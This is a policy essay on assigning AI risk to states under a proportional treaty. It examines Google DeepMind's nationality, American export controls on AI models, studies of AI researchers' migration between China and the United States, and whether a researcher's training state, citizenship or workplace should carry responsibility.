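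Neither Page nor Brin has a majority of the votes alone, so a voting test would identify a controller only if it added their votes together. American sanctions officials add ownership stakes together in this way, but British officials normally do not. Both founders are American citizens, so the test would assign the models to the United States if it combined their votes and to no state if it did not.

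A majority-ownership test is harder to apply because Alphabet's shares are widely scattered. The investment company BlackRock had 6.1 percent of the ordinary voting shares at its last report. Vanguard would have had about 8.5 percent if it still counted its subsidiaries' shares as its own, but it stopped doing so in January 2026 after an internal reorganisation. The subsidiaries now report separately, and Alphabet says it does not know how many shares each of them holds, so a large owner can drop out of the figures without selling any shares.

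### What the tests select

| Test | Deciding fact | State selected | How sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration of DeepMind Technologies | Incorporated in Britain in 2010 | United Kingdom | Certain |
| Registration of Google LLC or Alphabet | Both are American companies | United States | Certain |
| Headquarters of the laboratory | London | United Kingdom | Fairly sure |
| Ultimate parent | Alphabet, of Delaware and California | United States | Certain |
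| Majority ownership | Scattered shareholders | United States or none | Unsure |
| Voting control | Page and Brin together have 52.7 percent of votes | United States | Fairly sure, if officials add the votes |
| Staff | About 6,000 people in more than one country | Both | Sure of both states, unsure of the shares |
| Hardware | Other Alphabet companies run the machines | Probably the United States | Moderately sure |

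The headquarters result is less secure than it looks because, under the nerve-centre reading, it depends on which organisation counts as the developer. The laboratory's nerve centre is probably London, and Google's is Mountain View. Alphabet's *Form 10-K* for 2025 treats the development of frontier models as an activity of the whole group and reports the costs of that work separately from those of Google's businesses. All 15 Google products with at least half a billion users run on Gemini, so managers in London are unlikely to decide alone when to release a new version. They may have much more freedom over the research that precedes a release.

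An origin test would not settle the matter either, because Google formed the current laboratory by combining a British start-up with an American research team. The combined laboratory developed Gemini, so officials would have to trace individual researchers' contributions to decide which of the two groups it came from.

### How published counts treat the laboratory

Researchers who count AI models by country have already had to decide where Google DeepMind's models belong. In Stanford HAI's figures for 2025, Google has 12 notable models and the United Kingdom has one. The report assigns models to countries by authors' institutions, so a Gemini paper with authors in London and California could count for both the United Kingdom and the United States.

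If "institution" meant the office where each author works, the British total should probably be higher than one, because Google DeepMind has many researchers in London. The low figure suggests that the counters treat Google as an American institution wherever its authors work. A note in the report confirms that DeepMind's research goes under Google in the table of organisations, but the note does not cover the table of countries. Developers also announce some models without a paper that lists every author's affiliation, so the counters have little choice but to use the company's main address.

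Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, an older guide to the underlying records, explains that staff merge different names for the same organisation, so "Google Research" becomes "Google". The guide lists no column for an organisation's country and does not mention how to treat DeepMind, so it does not settle the laboratory's nationality.

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) credits the United Kingdom with 41 large-scale models, close to the European Union's 45. This is consistent with the single British model in the Stanford count, because Epoch AI's figure covers all years up to September 2025 and includes any model trained with more than 10²³ operations, far below the scale of the leading models. But Britain would seem much more important to a reader who saw only Epoch AI's figure than to one who saw only Stanford's.

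Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country* (2025) uses the same Epoch AI data and has a separate "Multinational" category. Its short description refers to the location of the authors' "primary organization", while its longer explanation allows one model to count for several countries. Under these descriptions, a Gemini model could plausibly be British, American, both or multinational. A multinational category is harmless in a chart, but in a risk metric it would contain scores for which no state was accountable.

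Earlier editions of the Stanford report gave the United Kingdom eight models for 2022 and four for 2023, the year DeepMind became Google DeepMind. The report may have started counting DeepMind's models as American, but the selection of models seems to have changed too, since the American count rose from 16 to 61 between the same two editions. Stanford HAI also warns that Epoch AI keeps adding older models, so totals in different editions may not match. Part of the fall could be real, if the merged laboratory put its effort into a few joint Gemini models instead of separate projects in London. Isolating the effect of recoding would require assigning each model on a fixed list to a country under both the old label and the new one.

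Woodward and Rogoyski cite a count in which the fifty top-ranked foundation models all come from the United States or China. Google's models are almost certainly among them, so the count must treat them as American. The University of Surrey's press release for the article says Britain has little frontier development of its own "despite being the birthplace of Google DeepMind". If the parties built their metric on such a list, they would give Britain no share of the laboratory before they had even discussed the attribution rule.

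### What could London require?

Britain has power over the laboratory mostly because people work at its offices in Britain. Parliament could require a licence for advanced AI research in the country and send inspectors to the offices. The government also decides which foreign researchers get work visas. Alphabet acknowledges that British data protection law already applies to everything the group does from premises in the country.

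The barristers' chambers 3PB describes three further powers that can limit what owners do with AI technology: export controls, secrecy directions and investment screening. The owner keeps the intellectual property but may have to wait for clearance before using or selling it. Investment screening under the National Security and Investment Act 2021 does not cover the purchase of DeepMind, because the Act applies only to deals completed since November 2020. Ministers could use it to examine a future sale of the British company or its technology.

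It is less clear that Britain could stop a training run. Ministers could forbid staff in London to start one, but colleagues in California might start it instead, on machines that British officials cannot switch off. A British export control could stop researchers in London from sending certain technical information abroad. But the relevant order defines "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use goods or software, and lawyers could dispute whether a model's weights fit that definition.

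Under a voluntary three-year memorandum with the UK government, Google DeepMind gives the AI Security Institute, the state body that tests advanced models, priority technical access to its frontier models. If Google withdrew, the institute could not enforce the memorandum, and the government would have to find a legal power to demand the same access.

### What could Washington require?

American authorities can regulate Alphabet directly. In 2025 California and New York passed laws that impose safety and reporting duties on developers of frontier models. The federal government can also restrict exports of AI chips, including those to a British data centre.

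In June 2026 the Commerce Department extended export controls to the models themselves. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the order covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign from American users at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. On 26 June the department exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and some trusted partners, but only for Mythos. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards.

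If the department sent Google the same letter about the next Gemini model, Google would need a licence before most of its researchers in London could use a model they had helped to build, because they are presumably foreign persons under American law. If Google could not get one, it would have to move the work to Americans or stop it. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, officials in Washington had already floated the idea, before the June order, of barring foreign employees at American laboratories from frontier models.

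Being an ally offers Britain only limited protection. A January 2025 rule would have given eighteen close allies easier access to American AI technology, but the Trump administration rescinded it before its main duties took effect. The first letter to Anthropic had no exception for allies. Key (2026) warned in the *New Statesman* that American companies might find hiring in London less worthwhile if such orders became frequent.

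The legal basis for this power is uncertain. Mayer Brown calls it novel to treat access to a running model as an export, given the department's earlier position on remote access. One of Anthropic's customers sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority. A court might limit the next order, but Anthropic's models were offline within days, before any court could rule.

Even at its widest, this power is better suited to stopping a developer than to supervising it. American inspectors cannot enter an office in London without British consent. They could ask Alphabet for documents and question managers in California, but they would depend on Britain to search the London office or compel its staff to testify.

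### The case for giving the United States everything

An American company pays for the research, and its corporate group runs the machines and puts Gemini into its products. Google LLC has promised in writing to keep the British company solvent for at least a year. Google could probably still train large models if it closed its London office, though perhaps worse ones, but the London researchers could not train anything of that size without Google's money and chips until they found another backer. By this comparison, decisions in the United States contribute more to the risk than decisions in Britain.

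The benefits also go mostly to the United States. DeepMind made a profit of £174 million after tax in 2024, but it earned this by supplying research for a fee. The income from Gemini goes to the companies that sell Google's advertising, subscriptions and cloud services. The United States can also do more to stop a dangerous training run, as the June order showed.

If one state carries the whole score, the two governments also do not have to agree on how much of a joint model came from each office. Otherwise, they might have to argue about this again for every release.

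### The case for a British share

The comparison with a closed London office depends on researchers being easy to replace. Hassabis and many of his senior colleagues work in London, and the laboratory was British for more than three years before Google bought it. If researchers are as hard to replace as the industry's salaries suggest, the people who design a model may contribute as much to its dangers as the people who pay for its computing power.

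Britain also supports the work and gains from it. DeepMind claims a British tax credit for research and development, which is state aid for the activity that creates the risk. The company's tax charge for 2024 was £57 million. The government also expects the memorandum to bring better public services and early access to scientific models. A state that invites a laboratory in, helps to fund it and shares the gains has a weak argument that none of the risk should be assigned to it.

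A zero share would also let Britain attract more of the laboratory's staff without adding to its treaty duties, and would give it less reason to pay for inspectors to watch them. The United States would be responsible for offices that its own officials cannot enter.

Supporters of the American position can reply that a treaty could oblige Britain to supervise the London office whatever Britain's share of the score. That seems right, and once both states have a duty to supervise what happens on their territory, the score matters mainly for dividing costs. If the whole score had to go to one state, the United States would be the better choice, because it has the parent company, most of the income and probably most of the hardware. Britain's claim to a share rests mainly on the staff.

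Officials could not calculate that part from public figures, because nobody outside Alphabet knows how many Google DeepMind researchers work in London. Alphabet could report the number each year. But if Google then moved 500 researchers from London to Mountain View, part of the score would shift from Britain to the United States, even if they kept building the same models for the same owner.

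## How much do AI researchers move between countries?

Alphabet would have personnel records of any staff Google moved from London to Mountain View, but nobody keeps a comparable record of researchers who change employers and countries. People who study this migration have to infer it from degrees, passports, employers or the addresses on papers, and who counts as a migrant depends on which of these they use.

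Suppose a researcher with Chinese citizenship earned her first degree in Singapore and her doctorate at Stanford, and now works for Google DeepMind in London. A study that classifies researchers by first degree would count her as Singaporean, and one that uses citizenship would count her as Chinese. One that uses current employer would count her as British, or as American if it assigns all Google staff to the country of Google's headquarters. A study of past affiliations would show her moving from Singapore to the United States to Britain, and China would not appear.

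National totals vary just as widely. The data company Zeki counts 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025. The research firm Digital Science counts 14,000 active AI researchers there and 51,000 in China, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Washington Post* article. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) classifies people by citizenship and finds that foreigners earn nearly half of the AI-relevant doctorates in the United States. Some of them presumably took their first degree there too, so a study based on first degrees would count them as American.

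### Fewer moves to the United States

Stanford HAI's 2026 *AI Index* reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in the last year. The data come from Zeki, which finds people through visible work such as papers, datasets and new models. A move presumably appears in the data when someone's later work comes from a different country. The index charts the net flow (arrivals minus departures) as a twelve-month average.

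For the United States, this average peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and was 26.0 in 2025. If these are monthly figures, which would explain the fractions, the country was gaining about 3,900 people a year at the peak and 312 a year in 2025.

The headline is about people moving to the United States, but the chart shows arrivals minus departures. If 1,000 researchers arrive each month and 870 leave, the net gain is 130. If departures then rise to 974 while arrivals stay the same, the net gain falls by 80 percent, to 26.

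The starting year also matters, because the net flow seems not to have declined throughout the eight years. If the headline percentages come from the charted series, it was about 236 a month in 2017, rose until 2022, then fell sharply to about 130 in 2024 before the latest drop. The latest figure is probably the least reliable, because a researcher who moved late in 2025 may not have published from the new address yet.

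Zeki's data also leave out talent in China, so the index is of little use for the route between China and the United States.

### Thirty to one

For every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one in China "made the opposite journey", according to the summary in The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), a reprint of an October 2026 *New York Times* article.

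The ratio comes from *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, a Carnegie Endowment study that Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published in September 2026. They examined people with papers at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine learning conference. The career data comes from OpenReview, the website NeurIPS uses for submissions, where researchers enter their own histories (Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). Of the 25,677 authors, Ma and Yang traced a little over 10,000 from first degree to current employer. They define a researcher's origin as the country of the first degree.

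The ratio compares the number of people with a Chinese first degree who work in the United States with the number with an American first degree who work in China. People count whether or not they moved in 2025, so a Tsinghua graduate who arrived in California in 2009 is one of the thirty. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) nevertheless describes the "one" as a researcher who moved from the United States to China.

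This ratio mostly leaves out returnees. If the Tsinghua graduate goes home to Beijing, she no longer counts toward the thirty, and she doesn't count toward the one because her first degree is Chinese. A Chinese citizen who earned a first degree in Michigan and then went home does count, but as an American in China.

The sample also contains far more Chinese graduates than American ones, 57 percent against 13 percent. Adjusting for this lowers the ratio, but a researcher with a Chinese first degree was still about seven times as likely to be working in the United States as one with an American first degree was to be working in China.

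The 30 to 1 ratio is also based on very few American graduates working in China. About 5,900 researchers in the sample had a Chinese first degree, and 31 percent of them, or about 1,800, worked outside China. Even if all 1,800 worked in the United States, a ratio of 30 to 1 would mean only about 60 American graduates in China. The ratio for 2022 was 46 to 1, but it came from a much smaller sample that may have included only a handful of American graduates in China, so the apparent narrowing since then could easily be noise.

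The Carnegie Endowment also reports that the United States "saw a net gain" of 2,145 researchers in 2025 and China a net loss of 1,729. These seem to be lifetime balances too, comparing where people work now with where they took their first degree. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives the unrounded share working in the United States as 34.2 percent, or about 3,520 of the 10,280 people in the sample. About 1,340 people in the sample took their first degree there. The difference is roughly 2,180, close to the published gain, and the same subtraction for China comes close to the published loss.

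### Six years of conference authors

The Carnegie study continues a series begun by the think tank MacroPolo, which closed in 2025. MacroPolo (2019) first looked up all 113 authors of talks at NeurIPS 2018 and a random 69 of the 1,087 other authors with Chinese surnames, using where each person earned their first degree as a rough guide to where they came from. It then drew a sample of 675 authors from the 2019 conference and repeated the exercise for 2022.

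The table combines the 2019 results reported in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang 2025) with later results from Carnegie.

| Share of NeurIPS authors in the sample | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| Working in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Of those with a Chinese first degree, working in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |

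The last row is the most informative about migration. Chinese graduates have become much more likely to work at home, and China has produced a larger share of the authors. Both changes would raise the share of researchers working in China even if nobody left an American job. Among researchers who work in the United States, the share with a Chinese first degree rose by four percentage points between 2022 and 2025. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* puts that share at 38 percent in 2022.

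The direction of these changes is fairly certain, but the exact numbers are not. Sheehan and Zhuang put the American share for 2022 at 42 percent, four percentage points below Carnegie's figure for the same conference. *The Economist* counted the 2025 authors itself and found that 51 percent had started in China, compared with Carnegie's 57 percent. Carnegie's sample is large but not random. It includes only people with complete career histories, and people who fill in their profiles carefully may differ from those who don't.

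NeurIPS authors are also a different group from the staff of the leading developers. Google was the top workplace in the 2022 sample, and Peking University was in the 2025 sample. Some of that change may reflect secrecy, since an engineer who trains Gemini has less freedom to publish than a doctoral student in Beijing. A treaty that used conference authors to divide risk among states would give a lot of weight to universities, which release hardly any notable models.

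### Following the same hundred people

Sheehan and Zhuang avoided the problem of changing samples by following one group over time. The 2019 sample contained 100 researchers who had a first degree from a Chinese university and were working or studying at an American institution. In late 2025, 87 of them were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors.

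This is much better evidence of movement than the thirty-to-one ratio, because the same people appear at both dates. Ten departures in six years is less than 2 percent a year. That fits the long-term pattern, in which about 90 percent of Chinese students who came to the United States for a doctorate stayed. But the group is small, so if it was representative, the true share that went to China could be from about 5 to 18 percent.

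These results are consistent with the rise in the number of Chinese graduates who work in China. Most of those who had already settled in America stayed, but a growing number of younger ones never went. Articles such as *The returnees* (Liu, 2026) describe a growing number of AI researchers going back to China. That may well be true too, since the number of Chinese researchers abroad has grown so much that even a steady rate of return would produce more returnees each year.

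The ten who left were unusually prominent. Two founded start-ups, two took leading roles at large technology companies and five became professors at top Chinese universities. Which researchers move may matter more for a risk metric than how many do.

### Who wrote DeepSeek's papers?

Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, drew their sample from a developer instead of a conference. They chose DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose reasoning model R1 startled American investors in January 2025. They searched OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, for the 223 people named on DeepSeek's five papers from January 2024 to February 2025, and found affiliations for 201.

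| Affiliations in OpenAlex | Authors | Share of the 201 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese institutions only | 111 | 55% |
| At least one Chinese institution | 197 | 98% |
| At least one American institution | 49 | 24% |
| Currently at a Chinese institution | 171 | 85% |
| Currently at an American institution | 15 | 7% |

Of the 49 authors with American experience, 31 had spent only one year in the United States and nine had spent five years or more. The largest group, 19 people, began in China, went abroad and returned. Another 11 began in the United States and ended in China, seven went from China to the United States and stayed, and six went back and forth. The rest took more complicated routes.

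OpenAlex takes affiliations mainly from publications, so these categories can miss places where someone studied or worked without publishing. A DeepSeek engineer who took a master's degree in Boston but published nothing there would count as having a purely Chinese career. Someone who graduated in Shanghai but first published as a doctoral student in California would appear to have "started" in the United States.

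The catalogue probably also mixes up people who share a name. The American institutions on the list include a children's hospital, a fuel cell manufacturer and Creative Commons, which writes copyright licences. One member of DeepSeek's core team is listed as having spent eight years at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Optica, a society for optics researchers. That would be an unusual career for someone who builds language models, and the record may belong to a physicist with the same name.

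Such mix-ups would make the share with American experience too high and the share with purely Chinese careers too low. They would also make the study's citation finding less reliable. Authors with American ties had a median of 565 citations, against 249 for all authors, but a record that merges two people has both more countries and more citations.

Zegart and Johnston conclude that the United States trains researchers but fails to keep them. Their sample cannot support that general claim because it includes only people who wrote papers for DeepSeek, a Chinese company. A Chinese student who earned a doctorate at Stanford and stayed in the United States to work at Google would almost certainly be left out. Sheehan and Zhuang started with people in the United States and found that 87 percent were still there. The DeepSeek study is much better evidence that a company can build a leading model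 with staff who mostly trained in China.

In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update by the same two researchers. It added DeepSeek's V3.2 and V4 papers, bringing the total to 356 authors. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5 percent) had spent their whole careers in China, a slightly smaller share than a year earlier. Eighty had an American affiliation, about 30 percent if the base is the same 271. Among those who had moved internationally, 70.3 percent ended up in China. Thirteen had spent at least five years in the United States, and most of them had also returned to China.

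The small fall in the home-trained share is hard to interpret because OpenAlex had no affiliations for 85 of the 356 authors, compared with only 22 of 223 in the first study. Ten of those 22 had a profile in the catalogue but no affiliation, and Zegart and Johnston thought these ten were probably junior. If many of the 85 are junior too, they may never have worked outside China, and the real share with purely Chinese careers may have risen.

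American developers depend on foreign training too. *The Economist* found that 15 percent of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university, and a leaked list suggested that half of the first members of Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China, as 凤凰网 reports. If a treaty divided a developer's score among the countries where its staff had studied, China would receive part of OpenAI's score and the United States part of DeepSeek's.

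### Founders and chief scientists

The best-documented returnee is Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. He earned his undergraduate degree at Tsinghua University in 2015 and his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where he was the lead author of several widely cited papers. According to The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026), he had interned at Google and Meta, and Apple wanted to hire him. His supervisor recalled that Yang thought he would always regret not trying to start a company.

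Even in this well-known case, the date of the move is uncertain. The Straits Times reports that Yang returned after he finished his doctorate in 2019, while Sheehan and Zhuang say he returned in 2023 to found Moonshot. The date affects what knowledge he could have brought with him. In 2019 OpenAI had not released GPT-3, and few people had trained a very large language model. By 2023 someone leaving an American laboratory might have known a good deal that was not in any paper.

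Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, hired a researcher with more recent experience, Yao Shunyu, and named him its chief AI scientist in December 2025. Yao had also studied at Tsinghua, then took a doctorate at Princeton and worked at OpenAI. His best-known papers, on getting language models to reason and act in steps, were free to read long before Tencent hired him, so the company was presumably paying for his judgement and experience.

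### What does a researcher carry across a border?

Developers can use research published in another country even if the researchers never move. Kaiming He studied at Tsinghua and in Hong Kong, then worked at Microsoft's research lab in Beijing, where he and his colleagues wrote the paper on ResNet, a design that made it practical to train much deeper neural networks. *Nature* found that the paper was the most cited of the century so far. He is now a professor at MIT and a scientist at Google DeepMind, but American developers could already read the paper and use the design before he moved to the United States.

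Unpublished know-how is different because researchers learn it by working together. It includes much of what they know about which experiments are worth running and why a large training run is failing. An analyst in *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) expects elite researchers to keep crossing borders while students and mid-career engineers find it harder, and warns that "what stops moving is the tacit layer". That is plausible, but no migration dataset measures the movement of tacit knowledge. OpenAlex can show that somebody spent a year in California, but not whether they worked alongside a team training a frontier model or in an unrelated part of computer science.

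Historians and economists have better evidence from earlier migrations, because political events sometimes moved many scientists at once for reasons unrelated to their research. In *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (2014), Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger studied chemists who fled from Nazi Germany to the United States. They compared American patents in the émigrés' fields with those in the fields of other German chemists. Patenting by American inventors rose by 31 percent in the émigrés' fields, mostly because new researchers entered them, not because established inventors became more productive.

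A 2012 study by George Borjas and Kirk Doran found a less encouraging result in mathematics. After the Soviet Union collapsed, many of its mathematicians moved to the United States. American mathematicians who worked on the same subjects then published less, and some moved to weaker universities or stopped publishing. The newcomers' work made up for the loss, but the study found no evidence that the total output of American mathematics had grown much.

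One likely reason for the contrast is that mathematicians were competing for a limited number of university posts, while industry could hire more chemists. AI could resemble either case. A famous returnee may attract students and investors to a new field, as the chemists did. But if a laboratory is short of chips, another researcher may only compete with colleagues for the same machines. Sheehan and Zhuang note that the United States has a major advantage in access to advanced chips, so a returnee might add less to a Chinese developer than the same person would to an American one.

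None of this evidence shows how much one researcher affects one model. Hundreds of people contribute to a large model, and their employers rarely publish who made which decision. It is also uncertain whether a researcher's move raises or lowers risk, because the researcher might improve a model's abilities, its safeguards or both. The studies of NeurIPS and DeepSeek authors do not separate people who work on safety from everyone else.

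It is also unclear what would have happened if a particular researcher had stayed. If Yang had taken a job at Apple, his investors might have funded another Chinese start-up, and some of Moonshot's engineers might have gone to DeepSeek or Alibaba. Similar models might then have arrived a few months later, or much later if Yang's own ideas were hard to replace. China had other capable developers by 2023, which makes a short delay more likely, but nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without Moonshot.

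## Should a state answer for researchers it trained or recruited?

The United States and China already restrict what people with valuable technical knowledge may do across borders, although evidence on how much one researcher matters is limited. Both have therefore had to decide which people are tied to which state. None of their rules makes a state answerable for a researcher, but they show which ties officials can check and enforce.

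### Exports inside an office

If a company in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there, the US Bureau of Industry and Security treats the release as a "deemed export" to that person's country. A demonstration, a spoken briefing or a site visit can count as a release, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*. The company needs a licence if it would need one to send the same technology to that country.

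Some people have ties to several countries, so the Bureau of Industry and Security uses their most recent citizenship or permanent residency. A researcher who was born in China and later became a permanent resident of Canada counts as Canadian. The bureau's *Deemed Exports FAQs* explains that the deemed export rule doesn't apply to her once she becomes a citizen or permanent resident of the United States. If her status is unclear, the bureau decides which country she has stronger ties to by looking at her family, profession, finances and job.

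The State Department's separate rules for military technology are stricter. Boston College explains that a release counts as an export to every country where the person has ever held citizenship, and to any country where she is a permanent resident. The same researcher would count as Chinese for life, and any citizenship she gained later would be added to the list.

Most of what a foreign student learns at an American university falls outside the Commerce Department's export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* exempts published information, the results of fundamental research and anything taught in a catalogue course. A Chinese doctoral student can therefore take home what she learned from lectures and papers. The controls target unpublished technology, which she is more likely to encounter at a company. The June 2026 order that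 cut off Anthropic's foreign employees from its newest models followed a similar logic.

### Americans in Chinese chip factories

In October 2022 the United States also restricted what its own people may do for Chinese chipmakers. The bureau wanted to limit exports that would advance China's military modernisation and surveillance, according to *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Most export controls apply to items with an American link, such as American parts or technology. The new rule also covered foreign-made items without such a link if a "US person" helped to supply them. US persons are American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, anyone in the United States, and American companies.

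*Prohibited US Person Activities* (Georgi, Hassoun and colleagues, 2022) lists the kinds of Chinese factory the prohibitions covered at first, including plants that made processors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below and plants that made flash memory chips with at least 128 layers.

eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, as in force in August 2026, applies to people who authorise a shipment, deliver the items or service them. It exempts clerical staff. It also exempts individuals who work for a company headquartered in the United States or a listed friendly country, unless that company is majority-owned by one headquartered in China or another embargoed place. According to Mondaq, the bureau did not want to make it unduly hard for Americans to work for American and allied companies.

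The exemption makes the licence requirement depend on a person's employer as well as their nationality. Suppose an American engineer repairs a Dutch machine in an advanced chip factory in Shanghai, and American export law doesn't cover the machine itself. She needs no licence under these provisions if the Dutch manufacturer employs her, but if the factory employs her, she needs one, which the bureau would normally refuse.

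These provisions concern chipmaking, so they would not require an American citizen to get a licence to train language models for a Beijing start-up. Another part of the regulation would require one if she knew that her work might help Chinese military intelligence.

### Permission to leave China

The Chinese government can stop people with sensitive knowledge from leaving. A State Council regulation that took effect on 15 September 2026 lets the commerce ministry and other central departments impose an exit ban on a Chinese citizen who has violated rules such as those on export control or technology transfer, if the violation may endanger the country's industrial or technological security. Article 4 sets these conditions, according to the translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026).

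Exit bans for other offences under the same article last six months to three years, but Zhou (2026) notes in *China's new exit and entry regulation* that the technology ban has no fixed limit. Officials must normally give written reasons and explain how to challenge the decision, but they may withhold both if notice could affect national security or a criminal investigation.

Song and Guan (2026), of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, argue that the regulation creates no new system of exit approvals, and that officials may not ban a person from leaving the country solely because of her job or employer. They advise companies to take particular care when a core team relocates or an employee joins a foreign competitor. Manus relocated its core team, and months before the regulation existed, the authorities barred two of its co-founders from leaving the country.

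Journalists have described travel approvals that go further than this text. On 26 May 2026, Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent* reported that founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed permission to travel abroad. Officials were choosing people by their importance to the country, not just by seniority or employer. Previously, some engineers had to report their trips but did not need approval.

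By late September, the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval even for short trips, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a second Bloomberg report. Beijing planned to extend the list over time. The measures are not a complete ban, and it is unclear whether they cover the families of everyone on the list, according to 黃's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026), a Taiwanese account of the same report.

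These reports rely on anonymous sources, and the industry ministry did not respond to the questions in May. If the reports are right, a researcher who has broken no rule may still need permission to leave. That requirement must have some basis other than Article 4, which applies only to people who have committed a violation.

These American and Chinese rules depend on a person's citizenship, residence, present location, employer and knowledge, not on where they studied. The United States claims authority over its own citizens in Shanghai, but it doesn't claim authority over Chinese citizens there just because they have American doctorates.

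### Four ways to count one researcher

The parties to a proportional treaty could assign researchers to states by citizenship, place of training or place of work, or leave researchers out of the metric.

Suppose a researcher was born in China, earned her doctorate in the United States and now works for a laboratory in Beijing. She is a Chinese citizen and has no American residence permit. The laboratory has a risk score of 100. The treaty assigns 60 points by the location of the laboratory's headquarters and hardware, which are all in China, and 40 by its staff. The treaty counts the laboratory's 200 researchers equally, so she accounts for 0.2 points.

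The table shows which state receives her 0.2 points, and what happens if she later moves to a Californian laboratory with the same score and number of staff and then becomes an American citizen.

| Rule | Working in Beijing | Working in California | After becoming an American citizen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | China | China | United States |
| Training, by doctorate | United States | United States | United States |
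| Workplace | China | United States | United States |
| Not at all | No points for her | No points for her | No points for her |

If the treaty leaves researchers out, it must assign all 100 points by headquarters and hardware. China then answers for the whole Beijing laboratory, and the researcher's move to California has no effect unless it changes the quality of either laboratory's models or safeguards.

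Only the training rule reduces China's share of her points while she works in Beijing. The effect could be large across a whole laboratory. If 60 of the 200 researchers (30 percent) had American doctorates, the United States would answer for 12 points of a Chinese laboratory's score. The share of DeepSeek's recent authors with an American affiliation is also about 30 percent.

The citizenship rule needs a way to handle dual citizens, such as a French-American colleague of the researcher in the example. The researcher causes no difficulty, because a Chinese citizen who has settled abroad and voluntarily takes another nationality automatically loses the Chinese one, as Song and Guan explain. For dual citizens, the treaty could copy the deemed-export rule and use the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency.

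The training rule needs a definition of training. If the researcher spent four years on a first degree in Beijing and five on a doctorate in the United States, dividing her points by years gives China 4/9 and the United States 5/9. But she has also learned a great deal at work. If each year in the Beijing laboratory counts as training too, the American share is 5/(9 + n) after n years, which falls to a third after six. This version therefore comes closer to the workplace rule the longer she works in Beijing.

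### Does training make a state responsible?

The argument for holding the training state responsible is that it helped cause the risk. Without her doctorate, the researcher might not be able to build advanced models. The United States gave her a visa, and public money probably paid for part of her research there.

But the United States can no longer tell her what to do. She is not a US person, and American inspectors cannot enter her laboratory, so the United States could not supervise her even if the treaty required it to. China can license her employer, inspect the laboratory and, as its recent measures show, decide whether she may travel.

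A supporter of the training rule can reply that a state doesn't need control to pay. Many people think rich countries owe something for emissions from decades ago, even though no government can take them back. By the same reasoning, the United States could help pay for inspections in Beijing without running them.

That reply works for payments in principle, but education is a weaker cause than emissions. Carbon dioxide warms the planet without anybody making a further choice, whereas a doctorate leads to a dangerous model only if the graduate chooses that work, an employer funds it and the state where she works allows it. She might instead have used the same education to design safeguards, or left the field.

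The causal argument is stronger for unpublished know-how that a researcher picked up at an American developer before she moved to Beijing. But the developer, not the state, taught her, and there is no public record of what she learned.

The training rule would also give the United States a reason to admit fewer Chinese doctoral students. About nine in ten have historically stayed in the country after their degrees, so most of those it turned away would probably have worked there. A recruiting state, by contrast, can inspect the laboratory where the researcher works now, so if a treaty assigns researchers to any state, the workplace is the best of the three ties for supervision.

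### Counting the researcher and the model

A laboratory's risk score presumably reflects how capable and how safe its models are, and its researchers built those models. If the treaty also assigns risk for the researchers, it may count the same risk twice.

In the example, the 40 staff points are part of the laboratory's 100. Suppose the drafters instead add 0.2 points for each researcher on top of the 100. The laboratory's total rises to 140, though the laboratory is no more dangerous. Under the workplace rule, China answers for all 140. Under the training rule, the United States could receive up to 40 points for models already counted in full against China.

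The drafters can avoid this by using staff only to divide a score between states, never to increase it. The remaining disagreement is about how much of the score to divide this way. Under the workplace rule, that doesn't matter for a laboratory whose people, machines and managers are all in one country.

Another reply is that researchers add to a state's risk before they have finished a model. Suppose a state recruits 200 experienced researchers and builds them a large data centre. Until they finish a model, the state scores zero on a metric based on existing models. A year later, the state might match the leading states, before the treaty's inspectors had hired anyone who could examine its laboratories. A metric that counted talent as capacity to build future models would give other states some warning.

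Where a researcher works matters more than where she trained when assigning AI risk to a state, because she can contribute to the next model only through her present or future employer. Her training may help predict how good she is, so it belongs in the estimate of capacity, but it does not show which state should answer for that capacity.

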